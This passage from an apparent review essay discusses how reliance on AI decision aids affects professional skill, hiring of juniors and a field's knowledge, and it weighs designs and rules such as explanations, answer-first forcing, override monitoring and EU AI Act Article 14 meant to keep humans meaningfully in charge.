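Some people do learn while using a system. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions, or asked it to explain the code it had written, scored about as well as those without AI. Those who handed over the coding, or relied on the assistant to fix their errors, scored below 40%. Each group had only a few people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may be better learners with any tool.

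Older research supports this. Bauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Smedley and Sutton in which "intentional learners", who set out to learn from an expert system, developed relatively high levels of knowledge. But explanations did not reliably teach people who were just trying to finish a task. Sutton and colleagues reported in 2018 that three decades of work on explanations had produced only modest gains in learning, and in some studies none.

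The accounting experiment by Arnold and colleagues is more encouraging, and it did not depend on what users chose to do. Over three days, 67 novice accountants used a system that advised them on their decisions in six client cases of increasing difficulty, re-created from real engagements. Some saw screens that grouped information the way experts do, while others saw a generic layout. Some also received explanations automatically, while others had to ask for them.

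Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations brought the accountants' understanding of how the information fitted together closer to that of experts. TTD2 predicts that beginners will miss this kind of knowledge. The accountants gained it while doing realistic work with a decision aid, so such aids do not inevitably keep beginners from learning it.

But every participant used some version of the system, so the experiment shows only that some designs teach more than others. It doesn't show whether any of them teaches as much as working without a system. Bastani's experiment did include that comparison, and its tutoring version only matched ordinary practice. A mental map like an expert's is also not the same as an expert's judgment, although earlier research has found that the two tend to go together.

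### If the system is always there

One objection is that none of this matters if the system stays available. In Bauer's experiment, the group that started with the model did better overall (66.8% against 62.7%), even though it worked without the model in the second half. It was 3.2 points behind in that half. If that gap had stayed the same, the group would have lost its overall lead only after working without the model for about three and a half times as long as it had worked with it.

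Bauer and colleagues reply that machine-learning systems are especially likely to become unusable. A model learns from past data, so its predictions can fail when the world changes. For example, a model trained during years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise. Until there is enough new data to retrain it, people have to make the decisions themselves, and their decisions help to produce that data. A company may also stop paying for a licence or lose access during an update. Such failures are most likely when conditions are unusual, which makes it harder for beginners to start learning then.

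Skill can matter even while the system works, because experienced people resist more of its errors. During most of Dratsch's mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and this resistance gave very experienced radiologists an advantage of about eight percentage points in overall accuracy over inexperienced ones. At the lung pathology system's much lower error rate, the advantage would be only 0.6 points. A hospital might reasonably decide that 0.6 points does not justify years of additional practice for routine cases, but decide otherwise if the rare errors kill patients.

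Some knowledge is useful even with a perfect system. For instance, a junior auditor still has to notice that a client has recorded a disputed invoice as an ordinary one before she enters it into the system.

The firm and the junior may also disagree about what is worth learning. The firm can keep its system, but she loses access to it when she changes jobs. She and her next employer then bear much of the harm from what she did not learn, so her present firm has less reason to pay for practice without the system.

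## What happens to a profession's knowledge

An audit firm whose juniors learn too little can hire experienced people from its competitors, but a whole profession has nowhere else to recruit. Proposition 8 predicts that the longer and more widely a field uses a decision aid, the more slowly its knowledge will grow.

Suppose every large audit firm buys the same system for estimating losses on unpaid invoices. Auditors who all start from its figure will disagree less, and fewer of them will learn to make the estimate well enough to improve on the usual method. Because the system learned from old files, it will keep applying their methods after failing customers have found new ways to hide their financial trouble.

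These effects can occur separately and need different remedies. For example, buying systems from several suppliers might bring back some disagreement, but it would not train anyone.

Sutton and colleagues argue that nearly all the systems in professional use automate current work and add nothing to a field's knowledge. They ask where growth will come from, and whether experts displaced by a system will simply move to another field. TTD2 also predicts that people will stop debating how to improve their profession, and that an occupation will lose its professional standing as these systems spread.

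### How to recognise stagnation

Researchers can test a doctor's skill by switching off her software, but they cannot rerun the past ten years of auditing without software to see what ideas auditors would have had. It may take decades to learn whether a new idea is useful, and a mature field may produce fewer new ideas even without software. If all the firms adopt similar systems at about the same time, researchers also have no firms without such systems to compare them with.

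A good measure would count changes in practice that turned out to be improvements, such as new audit tests that find more errors than the old ones in the same files. Researchers could compare countries or fields that adopted similar systems at different times. They could also look for earlier signs, such as how much practitioners differ when they judge the same case alone, or how long a field takes to notice that an accepted rule has stopped working. But less disagreement is an ambiguous sign, because people also agree more when they have found the right answer.

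### When everyone gets the same advice

Shared advice makes people's judgments more alike. If everyone moves their estimate three quarters of the way towards the same figure, the spread of the estimates shrinks by three quarters.

Taking a system's advice can help each person and still harm the group. Suppose 100 auditors estimate how many of a client's customers will fail to pay. Each auditor's error has a standard deviation of 20 customers, and the errors are independent. The system's error variance is a third of an auditor's, so the best weight of advice for each auditor is 0.75.

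| Standard deviation of the error | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor's estimate | 20 | 10 |
| Average of all 100 estimates | 2 | 8.7 |

Using the system makes each auditor twice as accurate, but it makes the average of their estimates about four times less accurate. The auditors' errors mostly cancel out when they work without the system, but when they use it, every estimate contains the same error, which averaging does not remove.

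The example exaggerates the harm, because real auditors learn from the same textbooks and training, so they tend to make similar mistakes. If the correlation between any two auditors' errors is above about 0.2, the system improves the group's average as well. A shared system can therefore do the most harm in a profession whose members thought independently before using it.

The evidence from real professionals is indirect. In the X-ray study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians agreed with the AI more after seeing its advice. People who move towards the same answer usually move towards each other, but the analysis didn't measure agreement among clinicians. Sutton and colleagues (2018) cite research by Wortmann, Fischer and Reinecke, who found less creativity among marketing managers who worked with machine-learning analytics, but managers could become less creative without their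 ideas becoming more alike.

### AI and the range of topics in science

Science offers a much larger body of evidence, though it concerns what people study rather than how they judge a case. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). They used a language model to identify the papers whose authors had used AI, about 311,000 (0.75%). They then represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured the width of the area that each sample of papers covered.

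The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over two hundred sub-fields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so knowledge would have seemed to be flourishing if judged by the number of publications.

Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite each other, which is a rough measure of the debate that TTD2 expects to stagnate. They did so 22% less often when the shared work was an AI paper than when it was a non-AI paper. Some of the papers that did not cite each other were on almost identical subjects, which suggests that scientists were duplicating work without knowing it. But the papers that built on any one AI paper covered a slightly wider range of subjects than those that built on a non-AI paper, so individual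 AI papers do not seem to lead to narrower research.

The researchers found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's funding priority or earlier impact made almost no difference. This supports the worry about systems that learn from the past. A question with little data so far is a poor candidate for AI, however important it is.

Hao and colleagues claim in their summary that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics in science, but their results don't show this. They compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, rather than science before and after AI. Adding a small number of narrowly focused papers to a broad literature does not narrow it unless scientists abandon other topics to write them. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Most of their data also predate language models, and many of the tools they counted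 analyse data without advising anyone on a decision.

### Fewer beginners

In the same data, research teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The gap in established scientists was much smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. Juniors who used AI were more likely to go on to lead research, which could make up for some of the smaller intake, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

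*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found a similar pattern in the American labour market. The study used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

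The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from people losing their jobs. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. One would expect this pattern if employers gave AI the routine work that used to justify hiring beginners.

A profession that hires fewer beginners now will have fewer people with ten years' experience a decade from now, even if every beginner learns well. The loss of experts could be smaller than 19%, though. Many exposed jobs, such as customer service, are not in the professions, and employers could train a smaller intake more carefully or recruit people at a later age. No one knows how many experts a field needs to keep advancing.

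Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 9. A national survey showed a gap of 2.2 points for 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. But the two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. That sector is closer to the work TTD describes than the labour market as a whole.

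### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of the fall in junior hiring is due to remote work. Juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly from colleagues, so employers have less reason to invest in them. Software developers and management consultants rank high on exposure to both AI and remote work, while electricians and janitors rank low on both. A researcher who looks only at AI may therefore blame AI for the effects of remote work.

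Lambert and Schindler studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025 when considered separately. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

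The timing somewhat supports their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes a study by the economist Joshua Mask that found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

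Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation on their payroll data. Accounting for remote work reduced the gap only from about 18 points to 15, and young people also lost ground in exposed jobs that they could not do from home, such as bank teller. The researchers then followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. On timing, they respond that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so the early decline returned these occupations to about their earlier position by November 2022, but the decline then continued for more than three years.

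The disagreement may come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and classified juniors largely by the position they filled, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and age. Both explanations could also be partly right. Either way, the profession would end up with fewer experts, but if remote work is the main cause, the decline is not evidence for proposition 8.

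### Wider access to what a profession already knows

Richard and Daniel Susskind, who study the future of the professions, think automating professional work is good for society. As Sutton and colleagues summarise their argument, professional firms limit who can get their services, and technology can bring the same help to many more people at a price they can afford. The technology breaks the work into routines that less qualified people can carry out with a system's help, so the disruption falls mainly on the professionals.

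Someone who cannot afford a lawyer often has to choose between a system's advice and none. Wider access could therefore outweigh a great deal of stagnation. Suppose new knowledge makes a profession's services 2% better each year, and that automation cuts this to 1% but doubles the number of people served. If quality starts out the same with or without automation, people as a whole would be better off with it for about seventy years.

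The calculation depends on knowledge continuing to grow. Tax law changes and diseases evolve, so a system that nobody can correct will get worse. Sutton and Arnold raised a related problem in their 1990s work on the ethics of expert systems. Sacrificing one specialist's expertise may be justified if it makes that expertise available to everyone, but the same reasoning may not hold if every specialist could be replaced. The Susskinds' case is strongest where a field's knowledge changes slowly, or where enough specialists remain to update the systems.

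There is little sign yet of the post-professional society that the Susskinds foresee. In 2018, Sutton and colleagues cited a 2013 forecast that technology could displace as many as 94% of accountants within ten years. Those ten years have passed, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job displacement in their data.

### A disproof in geometry

TTD2 itself predicts that AI may advance a profession's knowledge through new techniques. A discovery in mathematics is a good test of this because others can check a proof line by line.

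In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that the maximum would be *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs. Because δ is a fixed number above zero, the power does not approach 1. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

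Nine outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Tim Gowers and Sawin, published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). OpenAI had asked for the paper, but anyone with the necessary training can check the argument. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, one person used the model and two others verified the result.

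OpenAI's account of how the model found the proof is harder to check. The company says a general-purpose model worked autonomously, but it published only an abridged version of the model's reasoning. It had tried the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the announcement did not report how many of the others the model solved, so the discovery shows what such a model can do but not how often it succeeds.

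The proof is evidence against the idea that systems can only repeat past practice. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture, and the model presumably learned from their writing, yet it reached the opposite conclusion by applying algebraic number theory, the study of extensions of the whole numbers, to a problem in geometry. In 2018, Sutton and colleagues had listed analogies between distant fields as something humans do well and machines do not.

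It is less clear how much mathematicians learned. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were not new, although using them on this problem seems to have been new. It says several of the experts OpenAI consulted noted that a proof of the conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample. Such proofs usually require new insights that also help with other problems. Bloom asked himself whether the result had taught mathematicians something about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes", because it showed that number theory was far more useful there than they had suspected. Debate did not stagnate here either, since the AI's proof prompted both the companion paper and Sawin's improvement.

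This is enough to reject the view that AI cannot add to a field's knowledge. It is much weaker evidence against proposition 8, which is about the effects of practitioners relying on a system for years. OpenAI used its model to search for a discovery, not to advise people on everyday cases, and an auditor cannot check a new method as conclusively as a mathematician can check a proof. The mathematicians who checked this proof also had years of training in number theory or geometry, much of it before AI could help them.

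## Designs, working practices and rules meant to keep people in charge

The mathematicians could check the model's proof because they could follow it line by line. Designers of decision aids try to let doctors and auditors check a system's advice in a similar way by having the system explain it. Sutton and colleagues expect these explanations to help experts. The US Food and Drug Administration has also asked developers of medical AI to make its logic transparent so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

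### Explanations of the system's advice

An explanation is meant to influence the user at the moment they accept or reject the advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a flawed model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

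Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. Three of those predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had based its prediction on.

| Change from unaided accuracy (73.0%), in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
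|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased predictions, and even this could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with heatmaps, so the trial doesn't rule out useful protection. But the conditions favoured the heatmaps, because they showed the flaw on the screen. They highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan account. Clinicians still had to work out from a coloured patch that the model was in effect using the patient's age.

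Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a visual explanation. The second increase was not statistically significant.

The form of a language model's written explanation seems to matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

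Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Neither of the other formats significantly improved accuracy. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses most often when they saw the ranked list, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that same diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. With the other two formats, they repeated the wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases.

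The comparison is not quite fair, because GPT-4's accuracy varied with the format. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only an answer, while the first item on its list was right in 65%. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in different formats, and those it got wrong with the list may be ones that radiologists find hard too. The step-by-step group stayed ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the output was correct. But its advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

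The effort needed to check advice may explain why only some explanations help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the task alone. A radiologist can compare a sentence about a scan with the scan, but with a heatmap she has to guess how the marked region affected the model's output. Some explanations also make wrong advice easier to accept, as CORA's citations seem to have done for the dermatologists.

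### Answering before the advice appears

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before they accept an answer. It comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In AI systems, the usual method is to make users commit to an answer before they see the advice. Unlike an explanation, this step comes before the advice, so that users have their own answer to compare with the system's.

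Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users were less accepting of them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how willing someone is to think hard when nobody requires it.

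Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition, who presumably need such designs most. In another study, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation. Showing the complete solution worked better still, so withholding information does not always make people think harder.

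In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's diagnoses spent an average of 688 seconds on a case, compared with 631 for those who saw the diagnoses first, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the answer-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% more than in the AI-first group, and the difference became significant. Answering first did not put physicians off the tool, as about 95% in both groups said they would use it in their daily work.

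The physicians who answered first also did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial can't show whether forcing is worthwhile, because it included no deliberately wrong advice. Most of the system's output was good, so holding on to their own answers hurt the physicians' performance. Forcing should help when a system errs so often or so badly that preventing those errors outweighs the loss of good advice that people reject.

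Some systems don't give users time to answer on their own before the AI makes suggestions. The assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses. Where there is a natural pause, users should probably enter their first answer in a field that the model can't read, so that the model doesn't repeat it.

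Another form of forcing gives advice only on request. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for it. They would avoid wrong advice but also miss good advice.

The same researchers tried matching the kind of help to the person and the case. They recorded how 142 people responded to different kinds of support and trained a program to choose among them, either for accuracy during the task or for learning. In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the version trained for accuracy consistently led to more accurate decisions. The version trained for learning taught people more than the accuracy version did only in the first experiment, and only among those with a low need for cognition. A firm that adopted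 such a program would have to choose between accuracy and learning, and would need data on its employees' habits of thought, which they may not want to provide.

### Explanations aimed at a likely mistake

Most explanations justify the system's answer without mentioning the one the user had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations that compare the two. These explanations are meant to help people learn, so the outcome that matters is how well people do once they no longer have the system.

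Participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for each fictional person. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system tells the user that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates is better because it also improves flexibility. The researchers trained a model to predict what many people would choose, using the answers of earlier participants who had worked alone.

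The analysis covered 628 American adults in five groups. Everyone solved five problems alone, then 14 with their group's form of support, then five more alone. The AI's advice was right in about 71% of cases, while people without help were right in about 30%.

| Support during the 14 problems | Correct on the final unaided problems | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
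| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the user's own answer, given first | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

During the 14 assisted problems, people who saw the predicted mistake did about as well as those who saw ordinary explanations. On the five final problems, they scored eight percentage points higher, which is less than half a question. Their advantage over people who saw a random alternative was smaller and not quite statistically significant. So there is reasonable evidence that a contrast teaches more than a plain justification, but little evidence that the system has to guess the user's misconception correctly.

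The large gap between this group and the one without AI should be treated with more caution. The researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group without it, which may have widened the gap. People in the group without AI also just worked through the problems, whereas a trainee at work usually has a colleague or a manual to learn from.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI's advice was wrong, the answer predicted for the user was wrong too, so users chose between two wrong answers. In practice, the user's likely answer will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong. The explanation would then give users reasons to reject the correct answer, and this experiment can't show how often they would do so.

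Having to answer first should have made people more resistant to wrong advice, but the group that did so followed it as often as the others did. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a rebuttal of one's own answer is persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of having committed to it. These participants also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw the contrast before answering, although they had learned about as much. Across the groups with AI, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose a design that teaches.

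The experiment lasted one session and involved no professionals. Nearly every case in the task also offered facts to learn, and the researchers note that such opportunities are rarer in hiring.

### Screens organised the way an expert thinks

Arnold and colleagues improved novice accountants' understanding with screens that grouped information the way experts do. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic's summary of the published version of the study, designers should also match the form of the explanation to the user's knowledge and supply it automatically, so that the user has less to do.

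This addresses the surface knowledge that, according to TTD2, causes many novice errors. An auditor who sees the power to add suppliers listed next to the power to pay them may notice that one employee has both. The method suits expert systems, whose designers have to extract a specialist's knowledge anyway. For a machine-learning model, someone would have to draw up the expert's scheme separately, and the model might work very differently. The screen could then teach the user well but mislead her about how the system reached its advice.

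### Scheduled work without the system

Employers can also protect skills by having staff work unaided from time to time, so that they never go long without practice. No trial has yet shown how much unaided work is enough. The Polish endoscopists had regular days without AI, so if AI caused their drop in detection, those days did not prevent it.

Working without the software to preserve skill may also harm patients. At the detection rates in Repici's colonoscopy trial, a clinic that switched off its polyp-detection software for a fifth of its examinations would find adenomas in about three fewer of every 100 patients overall. Most of the missed growths would be small, but a clinic would still need some evidence that the practice preserves skill before accepting those misses. People could practise on stored images or old audit files without this risk to patients, although they may try harder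 on a test than in routine work.

Sánchez proposes that departments using AI audit unaided performance at regular intervals. He presents this as a question for research because nobody knows how often to test or how large a change the audit could detect. An individual doctor whose true detection rate is 28% will usually score between 19% and 37% over 100 examinations by chance alone. An audit of that size would miss most six-point declines, and could easily show a decline in a doctor whose skill had not changed. A department can reduce this chance variation by pooling its doctors' results, and can remove the differences between patients by using a set of stored cases with known answers.

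### Counting how often people overrule the system

Monitoring how often users override the system addresses reliance directly, and it is simple to do because the software can record each time a user rejects its advice. But Sánchez warns that the override rate is hard to interpret. A rate near zero may mean that people accept anything, or that the system is accurate, the cases are easy or the software makes disagreement difficult. A high rate may mean that people are vigilant, or that they have stopped reading the alerts.

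Suppose a system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each overrule it 50 times, an override rate of 5%. The first overrules 40 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. The second picks cases at random, so she overrules two or three of the wrong answers and 47 or 48 of the right ones. If every overruled wrong answer becomes a right one, the first reviewer reduces the errors from 50 to 20, while the second raises them to about 95.

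To tell the two apart, the employer has to find out who was right. It could follow up a random sample of cases, including ones where nobody objected, or put cases with known errors into training sessions. Putting false advice into live cases would measure vigilance best, but few hospitals could justify it. Setting a target for the override rate would make the rate useless as a measure, because staff could meet the target by overruling trivial points.

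### What audit firms say they do

The 14 people Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed described four safeguards that firms use against these risks: keeping the tools optional, limiting them to narrow tasks, making the process visible, and training junior staff to use the technology.

More than 10,000 people in 14 countries use one large firm's platform. For tests that involve many documents, such as checks on operating expenses, the firm wants the AI to do the first pass and the auditor to review the result. This is the reverse of a forcing design, because the auditor starts from the system's answer. The interviewees saw little danger in this, partly because the tasks are routine.

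The firms also count on auditors who learned the work by hand to recognise bad output. That safeguard is temporary, because the juniors who now receive the AI's first pass will be the reviewers in ten years. Several interviewees also worried that early-career staff would lose interest in routine work. One partner said that the tools will not become good enough if the firm gives them only small portions of the work, but that if they are given work that takes real judgment, auditors will lose the experience of doing it. But the same partner said that the skills juniors need for mundane tasks may become obsolete anyway.

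These interviews show only what people in and around firms say. Seethamraju and Hecimovic did not measure audit quality or anyone's skill, and they acknowledge that the picture may be optimistic. Training staff to operate a tool is not evidence that they can still do the task without it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

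These duties do not apply yet because, Sánchez reports, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. For stand-alone systems that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is a safety component of a product covered by other EU safety law, which includes most AI-enabled medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

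The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include auditing company accounts. A general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative may also fall outside the rules if its maker does not offer it as a medical device.

Awareness is a modest goal, since flawed advice misled the physicians in Qazi's trial even though they had trained in evaluating AI output. Sánchez observes that someone can satisfy a "human in the loop" requirement by signing a recommendation without examining it. Article 14 requires more than a signature, because the design has to make oversight possible, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch.

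### What an overseer can add

If the overseer always defers, her presence leaves the decisions as they were and changes only who answers for them. Even one who does intervene can make matters worse. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Oversight improves accuracy only if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

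If a system is right 95% of the time, an overseer who corrects half of its errors improves on its accuracy only if they change fewer than 2.6% of its right answers to wrong ones. The dermatologists who used CORA did not meet the condition, since they answered correctly in about a third of the cases it got wrong but gave a different answer in about a tenth of the cases it got right.

There are good reasons to have an overseer besides average accuracy. She may stop a system that suddenly fails, and a patient may want a person who can explain and answer for the decision. These roles call for different abilities. She must notice a failure to stop it, and that takes unaided skill, which years of deferring to the system may have weakened.

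Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one alert at a time can't detect failure rates like these. Sánchez therefore argues that hospitals should test a model on local patients before they use it, report its performance for different groups, and watch for changes in the data. These checks require people who know how to evaluate a model, but they don't rely on tired staff to stay vigilant.

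### Guidance for doctors and auditors

Professional guidance is mostly general so far. The World Health Organization's January 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, stresses transparency, human autonomy and oversight, but is not binding. Standards that require auditors to document their work have had a more direct effect. One manager told Seethamraju and Hecimovic that the firm rejects tools that work like "huge black boxes" because they would not meet these standards. Interviewees also said that standard setters lag well behind the technology, and that large firms hold back from using advanced tools because they fear penalties under future rules.

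Doctors may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. In a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez, Daniel Sokol reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation beyond the fact that the system produced it, and to write that reason down. The audit firms, by contrast, require managers to explain only why they left a mature tool unused. If only disagreement needs a reason, agreeing is quicker. Asking for reasons in both cases removes that incentive to agree, and the reasons would also help a hospital interpret its override rates.

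The advice has not been tested, and following it would take time in every case. Doctors in a hurry may paste in the same sentence each time. They could also ask the model to write the justification, and the file would then contain reasons generated by the model under the doctor's name.
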